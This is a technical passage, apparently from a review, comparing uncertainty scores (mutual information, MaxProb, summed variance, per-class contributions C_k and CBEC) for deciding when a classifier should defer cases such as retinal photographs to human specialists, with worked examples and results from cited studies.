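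MI and summed variance usually move together, but they can rank cases differently when a class is rare. The variance of a probability with mean μ_k cannot exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), as Toure and Stephens point out, so a class with a low average probability can add little to the sum. Suppose that for one photograph, half the samples give Grade 3 a probability of 0 and half give it 0.10. For another, half the samples give Grade 2 a probability of 0.44 and half give it 0.56. In both cases the remaining probability is on Grade 0. The summed variance is 0.005 for the first photograph and 0.007 for the second, but MI is 0.036 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Summed variance therefore ranks the photograph with possible severe disease below the other, while MI ranks it above, with a score five times as high. The retinal classifier gives Grade 3 an average probability of only about 0.06, so this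 situation is common in practice.

### One family of scores

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives all four scores from a single construction that begins with scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a set of probabilities once the true class is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe.

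Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the loss is one minus the probability given to whatever happens. Reporting 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but reporting 100% has an expected loss of 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Three proper rules matter here:

- Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.
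- Brier loss takes the squared gap between each class's probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) and adds up the gaps. In the rain example, reporting 70% costs 0.42 on average and reporting 100% costs 0.6.
- Zero-one loss is 0 if the class with the highest probability is the true one, and 1 otherwise.

Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast is not the only one that minimizes expected loss. For example, a forecaster gets the same loss by reporting 51% or 99%.

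We can turn a rule into uncertainty measures by treating each posterior sample as one possible version of the true probabilities. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting μ, averaged over those versions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the true version were known and predicted instead of μ. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
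|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy of the samples | MI |
| Brier | 1 − Σ_k μ_k² | Average of 1 − Σ_k p_k² | Summed variance |
| Zero-one | MaxProb | Average of 1 − max_k p_k | Average gap between a sample's highest probability and the probability it gives the predicted class |

For the photograph from the unfamiliar camera, zero-one loss gives a total uncertainty of 0.5. Each sample on its own has a 5% chance of error, so the aleatoric part is 0.05 and the epistemic part is 0.45. Hofman and colleagues say the zero-one epistemic measure was new to machine learning. It is zero whenever all the samples have the same top class, even if one gives that class a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99.

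Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, independently derived the same family. They also show that the epistemic measure depends on what is used in place of the unknown truth. Comparing each sample with the mean gives MI under log loss, while comparing the samples with one another gives the expected pairwise divergence, another known score. If the predictive mean is used as both the truth and the prediction, the epistemic measure is always zero.

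### Matching the score to the loss

This family includes many scores, and the choice among them depends on how the organisation judges the predictions it doesn't send to humans. Hofman and colleagues call this criterion the task loss. If a clinic counts errors, its task loss is zero-one loss. If it uses the probabilities themselves, for example to tell patients their risk, log or Brier loss may suit it better.

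They measure a ranking by the average task loss among the kept cases, averaged again over all coverages from 0 to 1. Their proposition is that the expected value of this average is lowest when the policy keeps cases in order of expected task loss, smallest first.

The proof uses the weight each case has in the average. With n cases, the one ranked safest is in the kept set at every coverage, and the one ranked last is in it only when the classifier decides all n cases. At each coverage, the loss of a kept case is divided by the number of cases kept. The case in position j therefore has a weight of 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n, which shrinks as j grows. The weighted sum is smallest when the smallest losses have the largest weights.

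With three cases, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the expected losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the best order gives a weighted sum of 0.52 and the reverse order gives 1.12.

The true expected loss of a prediction is unknown, so the score has to use the classifier's estimate. That estimate, averaged over the posterior samples, is the total uncertainty for that loss. The matched score is therefore the total measure in the table row for the task loss. For a clinic that counts errors, this is MaxProb. If some errors count more than others, it is the prediction's expected loss with each error weighted accordingly.

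This has two consequences that conflict with common practice. First, entropy is the wrong measure of total uncertainty when the loss counts errors, although it may be close. Second, no epistemic measure is matched to selective prediction under any loss, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether noise or ignorance caused it. Hofman and colleagues call it questionable to judge epistemic scores by their performance on selective prediction, since that isn't what the scores measure.

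To test the proposition, they trained random forests, each an ensemble of 20 decision trees, on two tabular datasets. The task in CoverType is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from cartographic data, and in Poker Hand it is to identify the hand a set of cards makes. The results below are error rates among the kept cases, averaged over all coverages, on 10,000 test cases and three runs.

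| Score | CoverType | Poker Hand |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Brier total | 0.217 | 0.159 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Zero-one epistemic | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Summed variance | 0.266 | 0.228 |
| MI | 0.276 | 0.224 |

MaxProb came first on both CoverType and Poker Hand. On CoverType, ranking cases by MI left about a third more errors among the kept cases than ranking them by MaxProb. On Poker Hand, MaxProb's lead over the Brier total was much smaller than the spread between runs (0.015).

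The evidence for matching the score to the other two losses is weaker. When the task loss was log loss, entropy beat MaxProb on both datasets, but the Brier total did slightly better than entropy (0.915 against 0.916 on CoverType, 0.734 against 0.736 on Poker Hand). When the task loss was Brier loss, the matched score won on Poker Hand but lost to MaxProb on CoverType by 0.002. These gaps are well within the noise. The experiments support matching when the loss counts errors, the most important case for deferral, but don't settle which score is best for log loss or Brier loss.

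Results for MI are similar with neural networks. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), MaxProb outperformed MI at selective classification on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The paper gives the same explanation, that errors come from both kinds of uncertainty but MI reflects only the epistemic kind.

The choice between MaxProb and entropy often matters less. An earlier version of *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that on CIFAR-10 the network usually gives substantial probability to only a few classes, and that with two classes all the measures of total uncertainty rank cases identically.

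### Where epistemic scores do better

MI has a stronger record at detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs from a camera that was absent from training. The usual test mixes images from the training source with images from elsewhere and measures how often a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Hofman and colleagues compared the three epistemic measures this way. These are some of their results:

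| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Source of samples | MI | Summed variance | Zero-one epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of 5 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | Ensemble of 5 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Dropout | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |

ImageNet is a large image collection with a thousand classes, and ImageNet-O contains objects from outside those classes that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar ones. Mutual information (MI) performed best in every comparison. The zero-one measure fails because the samples often agree on the top class even for an unfamiliar image, which makes the score exactly zero. Summed variance fell to 0.580, probably because most of the thousand classes have very low probabilities and so very low variances.

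That comparison leaves out MaxProb, which Toure and Stephens included in two other tests. In the first, a network trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten Japanese characters, and MI scored 0.724 while MaxProb scored 0.665. In the second, a network trained on intensive-care patients' records had to detect newborns, and MI scored 0.802 while MaxProb scored 0.688.

A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar photograph, and most errors in a settled clinic come from familiar photographs that are hard to grade. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks each image by how much more common it is in the new source than in the old one, a ratio that does not involve the classifier's predictions. MI's good results on these benchmarks are empirical, and Hofman and colleagues warn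 that its lead may depend on the kind of change. MI makes more sense as a separate alarm for a new camera than as the ranking for everyday deferral.

The third test was active learning, in which a model chooses which unlabelled cases people should label next. Deferral is similar when an organisation retrains its classifier on its reviewers' answers. Hofman and colleagues trained small networks with dropout on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and four collections of medical images. On the digits, they started each network with 100 labelled images and added 100 more in each of 50 rounds, choosing those with the highest epistemic score. The zero-one measure gave the lowest error for a given number of labels. They explain that a network learns most from a label when its samples disagree about the most likely class, and that the other measures are also affected by disagreements that would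 not change the prediction.

A larger benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, qualifies that result by comparing epistemic scores with total scores. The 2025 experiments had compared epistemic scores only with one another. On two tabular collections, selecting cases to label by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting them by epistemic uncertainty. None of the methods beat a plain network that selected the cases with the smallest gap between its top two classes, and most did not beat random choice. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty was at least as good as epistemic. The zero-one measure may therefore be the best epistemic score for choosing cases to label, but other kinds of score may work better.

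### When the reviewer can remove only part of the error

The matching result assumes that every deferred case carries the same penalty. If the reviewer also makes mistakes on ambiguous cases, the argument for an epistemic score is stronger.

Paplhám and colleagues make this precise with the idea of regret, the part of a classifier's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid, given the same input. They prove that if the aim is to minimise the expected loss on the kept cases, the best policy ranks by true total uncertainty. If the aim is to minimise the regret on those cases, it ranks by true epistemic uncertainty. If an organisation sets limits on both, the best score is a weighted sum,

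(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic,

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ the two parts count equally, which gives the same ranking as total uncertainty. At λ = 1 only the epistemic part counts.

Suppose the specialist can do no better than the best predictor that uses only the photograph. Deferring the blurred photograph doesn't reduce the chance of error, while deferring the one from the unfamiliar camera reduces it from 0.5 to 0.05. This reduction of 0.45 is the zero-one epistemic measure. MI is the expected regret under log loss, so it is only a proxy when the clinic counts errors.

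In practice the two aims are hard to tell apart. Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each image. One has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by each aim, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on this dataset. The images with the highest expected error nearly always had the most regret.

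Total error and regret differed on a few collections when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels and the remaining error was mostly ambiguity. On one collection of tree images, the correlation between them fell to 0.25. Current methods' separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates added little even in these cases, where they ought to be valuable. On the two collections where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal policies than its best single estimate did.

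### When a score can beat MaxProb

When a policy is judged by its error rate and sends cases to a reliable reviewer, no score can beat MaxProb if the probabilities are right for each photograph. This includes entropy and scores computed from posterior samples. A score that beats MaxProb on the error rate by more than chance must therefore be compensating for wrong probabilities.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for better uncertainty scores for 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, using only each network's raw outputs, called logits. A network normally converts its logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Cattelan and Silva adjusted the logits first, tuning the adjustment on 5,000 labelled images and testing it on the other 45,000. They measured how well each score ranked the images on a scale where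 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

For 58 of the 84 classifiers, a simple adjustment gave considerable gains over MaxProb. For the other 26, none of the adjustments helped. Two classifiers show the range:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, unadjusted | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy, unadjusted | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| MaxProb, adjusted | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| Entropy, adjusted | 0.172 | 0.184 |
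| Highest adjusted logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is by far the more accurate classifier, but its probabilities predicted its errors poorly. No MaxProb threshold could bring its error rate on the images it kept below 5%. After the adjustment, it could keep 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

The adjustment that worked best subtracts the average logit from each logit, then divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, (|z₁|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p). The highest adjusted logit is the confidence. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune p nearly perfectly, and the method needs no posterior samples.

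Rescaling the logits can change the ranking. Suppose a network with a thousand classes gives one image a top probability of 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999 classes. It gives a second image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. MaxProb defers the first image first. But if the network tends to put a little probability on every class, the first image has no plausible alternative to its top class, while the second image does. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which is the same as doubling the logits, reverses the order by raising the first image's top probability to 0.999 and the second's to 0.69. Entropy overstates the first image's uncertainty even more than MaxProb does because it counts all 999 other classes, which is consistent with its poor result on EfficientNet-V2-XL. With only two classes, doubling the logits cannot change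 the order.

Cattelan and Silva found that the usual problem was too little confidence, not too much. They suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which teaches the network to give the true class a little less than all of the probability. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) supports this explanation. Label smoothing lowers the highest logits unevenly, so wrong predictions end up with larger logits than right ones with the same top probability. Dividing by the size of the logits makes the wrong predictions look less certain again. In networks trained with ordinary labels, right and wrong predictions with the same top probability have similar logits, and the adjustment does not help.

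Once adjusted, MaxProb and entropy performed almost identically, and a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined how well it did at selective classification. This is strong evidence that scores beat MaxProb by correcting the probabilities. A new score should therefore be compared with an adjusted MaxProb, because beating the unadjusted version may require only a few hundred labelled images and a line of code.

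Posterior samples do not guarantee sound probabilities either. The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues held the samples fixed and changed only the score. The table gives the average percentage of errors among kept ImageNet images over all coverages:

| Source of samples | MaxProb | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of separate networks | 6.76 | 6.55 |
| Dropout | 8.50 | 7.95 |
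| Bayesian neural network | 8.00 | 7.02 |
| Laplace approximation (weights drawn from around their trained values) | 7.77 | 8.43 |
| SubEnsemble (an ensemble whose members rarely disagree) | 7.52 | 9.80 |

The benchmark's conclusion that the total measures are nearly interchangeable is fair for CIFAR-10, where the ensemble scored 0.30 with either, but several of the gaps on ImageNet are many times larger than the variation between runs. Entropy beat MaxProb for five of the eight methods tested. Under the matching result, this should not happen if the averaged probabilities are right, so they are probably wrong for those methods. The better score depends on the method, so an organisation has to compare the two on its own labelled cases. That comparison should include a single ordinary network, which the same benchmark found highly competitive at selective prediction.

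The other condition is that all errors are equally serious, and in the retinal case they are not. Toure and Stephens judged scores by the critical false negative rate, the share of critical images not sent to humans that the classifier grades as safe. They measured the area under the curve of this rate over all coverages, where a lower area is safer. The area was 0.639 for MaxProb, 0.604 for entropy, 0.457 for summed variance and 0.436 for MI. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on CoverType.

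The result is consistent with the proposition, which covers the average loss per kept case, not the critical false negative rate. That rate ignores errors on healthy eyes and rises when a correctly graded critical image is deferred, so MaxProb is not the matched score for it. But neither MI nor MaxProb distinguishes critical grades from safe ones, so MI's lead cannot come from accounting for the costs of different errors. More likely, the classifier confidently grades many diseased eyes as healthy, and disagreement among the samples reveals some of these errors.

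## Uncertainty scores that say which classes are in doubt

Mutual information measures how much predictions for a case differ across posterior samples, but not whether they differ on mild or severe disease. Toure and Stephens split mutual information into one share per class, the per-class epistemic contribution C_k, so a clinic can rank photographs by the shares of the critical grades alone.

### Splitting mutual information among the classes

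The split comes from approximating one of the two terms in MI, the average entropy of the samples, in four steps.

1. Entropy has one term per class, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k. Its first derivative with respect to p_k is −1 − ln p_k, and its second derivative is −1/p_k.
2. Each term contains only one class's probability, so every mixed second derivative is zero. The matrix of second derivatives has −1/p_k along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
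3. A second-order Taylor expansion around the predictive mean μ then gives the entropy of a single sample as approximately H(μ) − Σ_k (1 + ln μ_k)(p_k − μ_k) − ½ Σ_k (p_k − μ_k)² / μ_k.
4. Now average over the samples. The middle term disappears because deviations from a mean average to zero, and the squared deviations average to the variance σ_k². The average entropy is therefore about H(μ) − ½ Σ_k σ_k² / μ_k.

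Subtracting this from H(μ) leaves MI ≈ Σ_k σ_k² / (2μ_k). The part that belongs to class k is

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k),

the variance of the class's probability divided by twice its mean. The zeros in step 2 make this possible. Without them, the expansion would contain terms for pairs of classes, with no obvious way to divide them.

Suppose two equally likely samples give some class a probability of 0.02 and 0.18, and give Grade 0 the rest.

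| | Mean | Variance | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class in doubt | 0.10 | 0.0064 | 0.032 |
| Grade 0 | 0.90 | 0.0064 | 0.004 |
| Total | | | 0.036 |

The exact MI is 0.040, so the approximation is about 12% too low. (Toure and Stephens divide the squared deviations by S − 1 instead of S. That would double the figures for two samples but adds only 3% for 30, and it doesn't affect the ranking.)

If the class in doubt is Grade 1, the critical grades have zero probability in both samples, so C_2 and C_3 are 0. If it is Grade 2, C_2 is 0.032. The one-number scores are the same in both cases: MaxProb is 0.10, entropy 0.33, MI 0.040 and summed variance 0.013. Toure and Stephens use the difference in C_k by ranking photographs by either its largest value among the critical classes or its sum over them.

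On the 7,948 retinal test images, the sum of all four C_k ranked cases almost exactly as MI did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The individual values are harder to interpret. On the 107 severe cases that the classifier graded as healthy, the largest contribution came from moderate disease, with an average C_2 of 0.012, while C_3, for severe disease, averaged 0.002. This is acceptable for a deferral policy because both grades are critical, but a specialist should not read the largest C_k as a suggested diagnosis. C_2 was also the largest on healthy eyes that the classifier graded correctly, where it averaged 0.007.

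### Why raw variance misses rare classes

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, had already proposed a simpler per-class measure, the variance σ_k² itself. Its weakness is that it cannot exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), because the square of a probability is never more than the probability itself. This limit is 0.25 for a class with a mean of 0.5, but only 0.0099 for a class with a mean of 0.01, however strongly the samples disagree.

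Dividing the variance by 2μ_k changes its ceiling to (1 − μ_k)/2, which is 0.25 for the common class and 0.495 for the rare one. In the previous section's example, one photograph's samples give Grade 3 a probability of 0 or 0.10, and another's give Grade 2 a probability of 0.44 or 0.56. The first photograph, the possible severe case, has the lower raw variance (0.0025 against 0.0036), but its C_k is about seven times higher (0.025 against 0.0036).

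The division also makes the score depend on which grade the classifier favours. If we swap the grades in the worked example, so that Grade 2 has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.82 and Grade 0 has the rest, the variance of Grade 2 is unchanged, but C_2 falls from 0.032 to 0.004. Ranking by critical C_k therefore tends to defer a "healthy" prediction with some disagreement about disease before a "disease" prediction with the same disagreement. Missing a critical case is the more serious error, so the clinic usually wants this order.

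Toure and Stephens tested the effect of rarity by training a network on four kinds of clothing, with one kind cut to 10% of its training images. On test images of that kind, the average probability of the class fell from 0.93 to 0.73, its variance rose 2.7-fold and its C_k rose 4.2-fold, so C_k was more sensitive to the missing data, as intended. But the class still had a high probability on these images, so variance was not close to its ceiling. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a class whose average probability is 0.06, like Grade 3 in the retinal data.

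Because of the division, C_k depends on the location of the sampled probabilities as well as on how much they disagree. If every sample's probability for a class rises by 0.15, the samples disagree exactly as much as before, but C_k falls. Some researchers require an epistemic measure to stay the same under such a shift. Variance meets this requirement, but C_k and MI do not.

### When the approximation fails

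A second-order expansion works well when the samples lie close to their mean. It can fail badly when most passes give a class almost no probability and one pass gives it a lot, which is common for rare classes. Toure and Stephens check for this with the next term of the expansion. Writing m_k for the average cubed deviation of class k's probability from its mean, the size of that term relative to C_k is

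|m_k| / (3 μ_k σ_k²).

They treat C_k as unreliable when this skewness ratio exceeds 0.3, and describe the cutoff as a practical tolerance that depends on the task.

Suppose nine of ten passes give Grade 3 a probability of 0.01 and the tenth gives it 0.31. The mean is 0.04, C_3 is 0.101 and the skewness ratio is 2.0, far above the cutoff. C_3 is about twice the class's true share of MI, which is 0.051. Including the third-order term changes C_3 to −0.101, which makes no sense because uncertainty can't be negative. Toure and Stephens therefore use the ratio only as a warning.

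A low ratio does not guarantee that the total is close to MI either. In the worked example with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18, the samples are symmetric around their mean, so the ratio is zero, but the total is 12% below MI.

The true share in these examples comes from an exact formula. Entropy is a sum over classes, so MI is the sum of one term per class, M_k, which is the average of p_k ln p_k over the passes, minus μ_k ln μ_k. Toure and Stephens give this identity but prefer C_k because M_k also shrinks towards zero for rare classes. In an extreme case, where one pass in a hundred gives Grade 3 a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, M_3 is 0.046 and C_3 is 0.495, while the MI of the whole case is only 0.056. C_3 is nine times the total MI, so it cannot be a share of it. C_k is a different score that gives rare classes extra weight. That may well be useful for deferral, but the link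 to MI is not evidence that it is, so it has to be tested on deferral results. Toure and Stephens tested ten scores but did not include M_k, the obvious comparison.

How often C_k passes the check depends on the class and on the source of the samples. With the Bayesian retinal network, it passed about 95% of the time for Grade 0, 97% for Grade 1, 82% for Grade 2 and 63% for Grade 3, so the approximation was weakest for the grade that a clinic most needs to catch. All four values passed on only 57% of images. For Grade 3, the pass rate was 22% with dropout and 85% with five separately fine-tuned networks.

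With a hundred classes, most have tiny means, and dividing by those means inflates the sum. On CIFAR-100, the sum exceeded MI by 17% to 89%, depending on the model. For such cases, Toure and Stephens suggest summing C_k over only the most probable classes, or weighting each C_k by its mean.

### Other ways to target the critical classes

A simple alternative is one-vs-all MI, which scores each class separately. For class k, it reduces every sample to two numbers, the probability of k and the probability of all other classes combined, and computes MI from those. It is exact and needs no skewness check, but the values for different classes overlap, so they don't add up to the MI of the case. In the worked example, Grade 2 and Grade 0 both have a one-vs-all MI of 0.040, because no other grade has any probability and both scores are therefore computed from the same two numbers.

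One-vs-all MI and C_k can both be high when the samples differ in a way that doesn't affect treatment. Suppose one sample gives Grades 0, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. C_2 and C_3 are both 0.025, but both samples give the patient a 40% chance of needing treatment. They differ only in how they split that 40% between the two critical grades.

Toure and Stephens designed cross-boundary epistemic confusion (CBEC) to exclude such cases. For every pair of a safe class i and a critical class j, it takes the geometric mean of their two contributions and multiplies it by the strength of any negative correlation between their probabilities:

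CBEC = Σ_i Σ_j √(C_i C_j) · max(0, −r_ij)

Here r_ij is the correlation between the two classes' probabilities across the samples. A pair adds to the score only if both classes are in doubt and one gains probability when the other loses it. In the example with two critical grades, Grade 0's probability is the same in every sample, so CBEC is 0. In the worked example with Grade 2 in doubt, the correlation is −1 and CBEC is √(0.032 × 0.0036), or about 0.011.

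The correlation is computed directly from the samples, so a poor Taylor approximation does not affect it. The square root also reduces the effect of an inflated C_k, since a fourfold error in one contribution only doubles the result. But CBEC needs enough samples to estimate a correlation. With two samples, any correlation is either 1 or −1, and with five the estimate is very rough. CBEC is also symmetric, so swapping the probabilities of Grade 0 and Grade 2 leaves it unchanged, even though the likely error is a missed case for one photograph and only a false alarm for the other.

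A more direct way to find disagreement across the boundary is to add up the probabilities of the safe classes and of the critical classes in each sample, then compute MI on the two totals. Toure and Stephens report in a footnote that this two-group MI nearly ties with the best C_k score on the Bayesian retinal model. They left it out of the main comparison partly because their calculation failed when one group had almost all the probability.

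Both CBEC and the two-group MI are zero for the patient with an undisputed 40% chance of needing treatment. No score that measures only disagreement can reflect the uncertainty about whether that patient needs treatment.

Evidential deep learning needs only one pass through the network, which outputs a positive number α_k for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. If α_0 is their total, the probability of class k has mean μ_k = α_k/α_0 and variance μ_k(1 − μ_k)/(α_0 + 1). Duan and colleagues (2024) derived the variances and covariances of all the classes from these formulas, which gives a score for each class.

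The shortcut assumes that the uncertainty follows a Dirichlet distribution. Toure and Stephens object that the predictions of deep networks rarely do. Once the means are fixed, a single number, α_0, describes all the disagreement. If Grades 2 and 3 each have a mean of 0.10, a Dirichlet distribution has to assign them the same variance, even if separate networks would give Grade 2 anything from 0.02 to 0.18 and all give Grade 3 exactly 0.10. The shortcut is therefore least suited to showing which class is in doubt.

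### Do these scores measure epistemic uncertainty?

C_k is considered epistemic because it is based on MI, but researchers dispute whether MI separates what a model has not learned from noise in the data. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared MI with the average entropy of the samples, the usual aleatoric measure, for twelve ways of producing a distribution of predictions. The two measures should be able to vary independently, but their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

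Some correlation is to be expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45 and concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If hard cases really are both noisy and poorly learned, accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must also be correlated. They propose that each estimate should change with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure (consistency) and should not change when only the other kind does (orthogonality). Consistency alone is too weak a test, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and so passes without separating them.

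The reply is strongest for CIFAR-10, where Paplhám and colleagues used the repeated human labels described earlier and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two components of a network's expected loss. Accurate estimates of those components would therefore have a correlation of about 0.88, as the estimates here do. On their other image collections the true correlation was at most 0.62, and nobody has a comparable figure for ImageNet.

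To test their conditions, de Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty, and then on data with a growing share of shuffled labels, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. They checked whether each estimate moved with the loss of accuracy. On small datasets, MI mostly behaved consistently, but no method was fully orthogonal. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, MI did well on both conditions. Its correlation with lost accuracy was 0.97 when the amount of data was reduced and 0.015 when labels were shuffled. The average entropy failed because it was almost as strongly correlated with accuracy when only the amount of data changed.

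This result is fairly encouraging for MI, but the test compares averages over a whole dataset. Deferral depends on how individual cases are ranked, and as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, an accurate average does not guarantee an accurate estimate for each case.

### Tests with noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs

Toure and Stephens ran a similar noise test on the sum of the C_k. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and measured uncertainty on clean test images. They then divided the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means the noise did not leak into the epistemic score, and they regard anything above 0.3 as substantial leakage.

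With networks trained from scratch, both scores did very well. On pictures of clothing, the ratio was at most 0.023 for MI and 0.005 for the sum of the C_k, and across the two datasets the sum had the lower ratio in nine of ten comparisons. The picture changed when they took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a new Bayesian final layer. These are the ratios on CIFAR-10, with MI first and the sum of the C_k second:

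| Labels replaced | Trained from scratch | Frozen features, low-rank layer | Frozen features, full-rank layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040, 0.047 | 1.830, 1.970 | 0.325, 0.362 |
| 30% | 0.009, 0.004 | 0.991, 1.039 | 0.077, 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.020, 0.017 | 0.737, 0.760 | 0.026, 0.016 |

Unlike a full-rank layer, a low-rank layer restricts how the weights can vary together. The network trained from scratch in this table was also low-rank.

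Toure and Stephens conclude that the training method causes the problem and that no Bayesian layer they tried could compensate for it. Their figures don't support the second conclusion, because the full-rank layer brought the ratio below 0.3 once 20% or more of the labels were random. Their comparison also changes the architecture along with the training method, since the network trained from scratch had three convolutional layers and the frozen one was a much larger ResNet. Still, de Jong and colleagues independently found a related problem. When they started an ensemble from ImageNet weights and trained all of it further on CIFAR-10, their combined error for the two conditions was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Many organisations build classifiers from pretrained networks, so they should run their own noise test before treating MI or C_k as a measure of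 epistemic uncertainty.

Even a perfect epistemic score might not have a ratio of exactly zero. A network learns less from a thousand labels when half of them are random, so the noise should also add some real epistemic uncertainty. The test also covers only the sum of the C_k, not the critical-class values that a clinic would use.

The other common test is whether a score is higher for unfamiliar inputs. Toure and Stephens included more scores in the two tests described earlier, on Japanese characters and newborns. As before, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

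| Score | Clothing, then characters | Intensive care, then newborns |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Summed variance | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Sum of the C_k | 0.735 | 0.815 |
| Best single C_k | 0.683 (bags) | 0.773 (survival) |
| Worst single C_k | 0.537 (ankle boots) | 0.740 (death) |

The sum of the C_k has a small lead over MI, comparable to the variation between training runs. When an ensemble replaced the Bayesian network on the newborn test, the lead shrank to 0.001 (0.753 against 0.752). In the intensive-care data, death is the critical outcome, but on newborns its C_k rose only 1.30-fold on average, compared with 2.15-fold for survival. Ranking by the critical class alone therefore made newborns harder to detect. A policy that defers by critical C_k needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, and that check should use all the classes.

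Detecting unfamiliar images well is weak evidence that a score is epistemic in the sense that matters for deferral. Paplhám and colleagues ranked their fourteen methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by regret, the avoidable part of the loss. Under log loss on CIFAR-10, a method could be among the best in one ranking and among the worst in the other. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the training images and 0.04 for very different ones.

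### Why a lower error rate is not evidence either

A wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from noise in the input or from too little relevant training data, and deferral can remove both kinds of error. So if deferring by MI or C_k leaves fewer errors, that doesn't show that the score detects gaps in the training data. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 50 of 100 blurred photographs and 50 of 100 photographs from an unfamiliar camera, deferring either group removes 50 errors.

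In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) make this point about robots that ask for help. They add that the problem persists if the evaluation assumes that whoever receives the case always gets it right. In their experiments, they pass the most uncertain situations to a stronger but fallible robot controller and measure the change in success, which can be negative. Handing over a case gains nothing if chance affects both controllers equally, so this measure gives a score less credit for detecting mere ambiguity.

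A clinic can do the same by having specialists grade the deferred photographs, then subtracting the errors they introduce from the errors they correct. This count still doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty if the specialists know things the photographs don't show, but it measures the benefit the clinic wants from deferral.

### The objection from expected cost

The most serious objection to C_k is that, under the expected-cost rule described earlier, disagreement among the samples should not affect the decision. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so averaging it over the samples gives the same result as calculating it from the predictive mean. The objection assumes that error costs are fixed, every review costs the same, and the specialist is always right.

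Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, state the result formally for Bayesian classifiers with a fixed loss for each rejection. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes the same view of uncertainty measures in general, holding that a decision-maker's loss function and beliefs fully determine the measure, which is the smallest expected loss under those beliefs.

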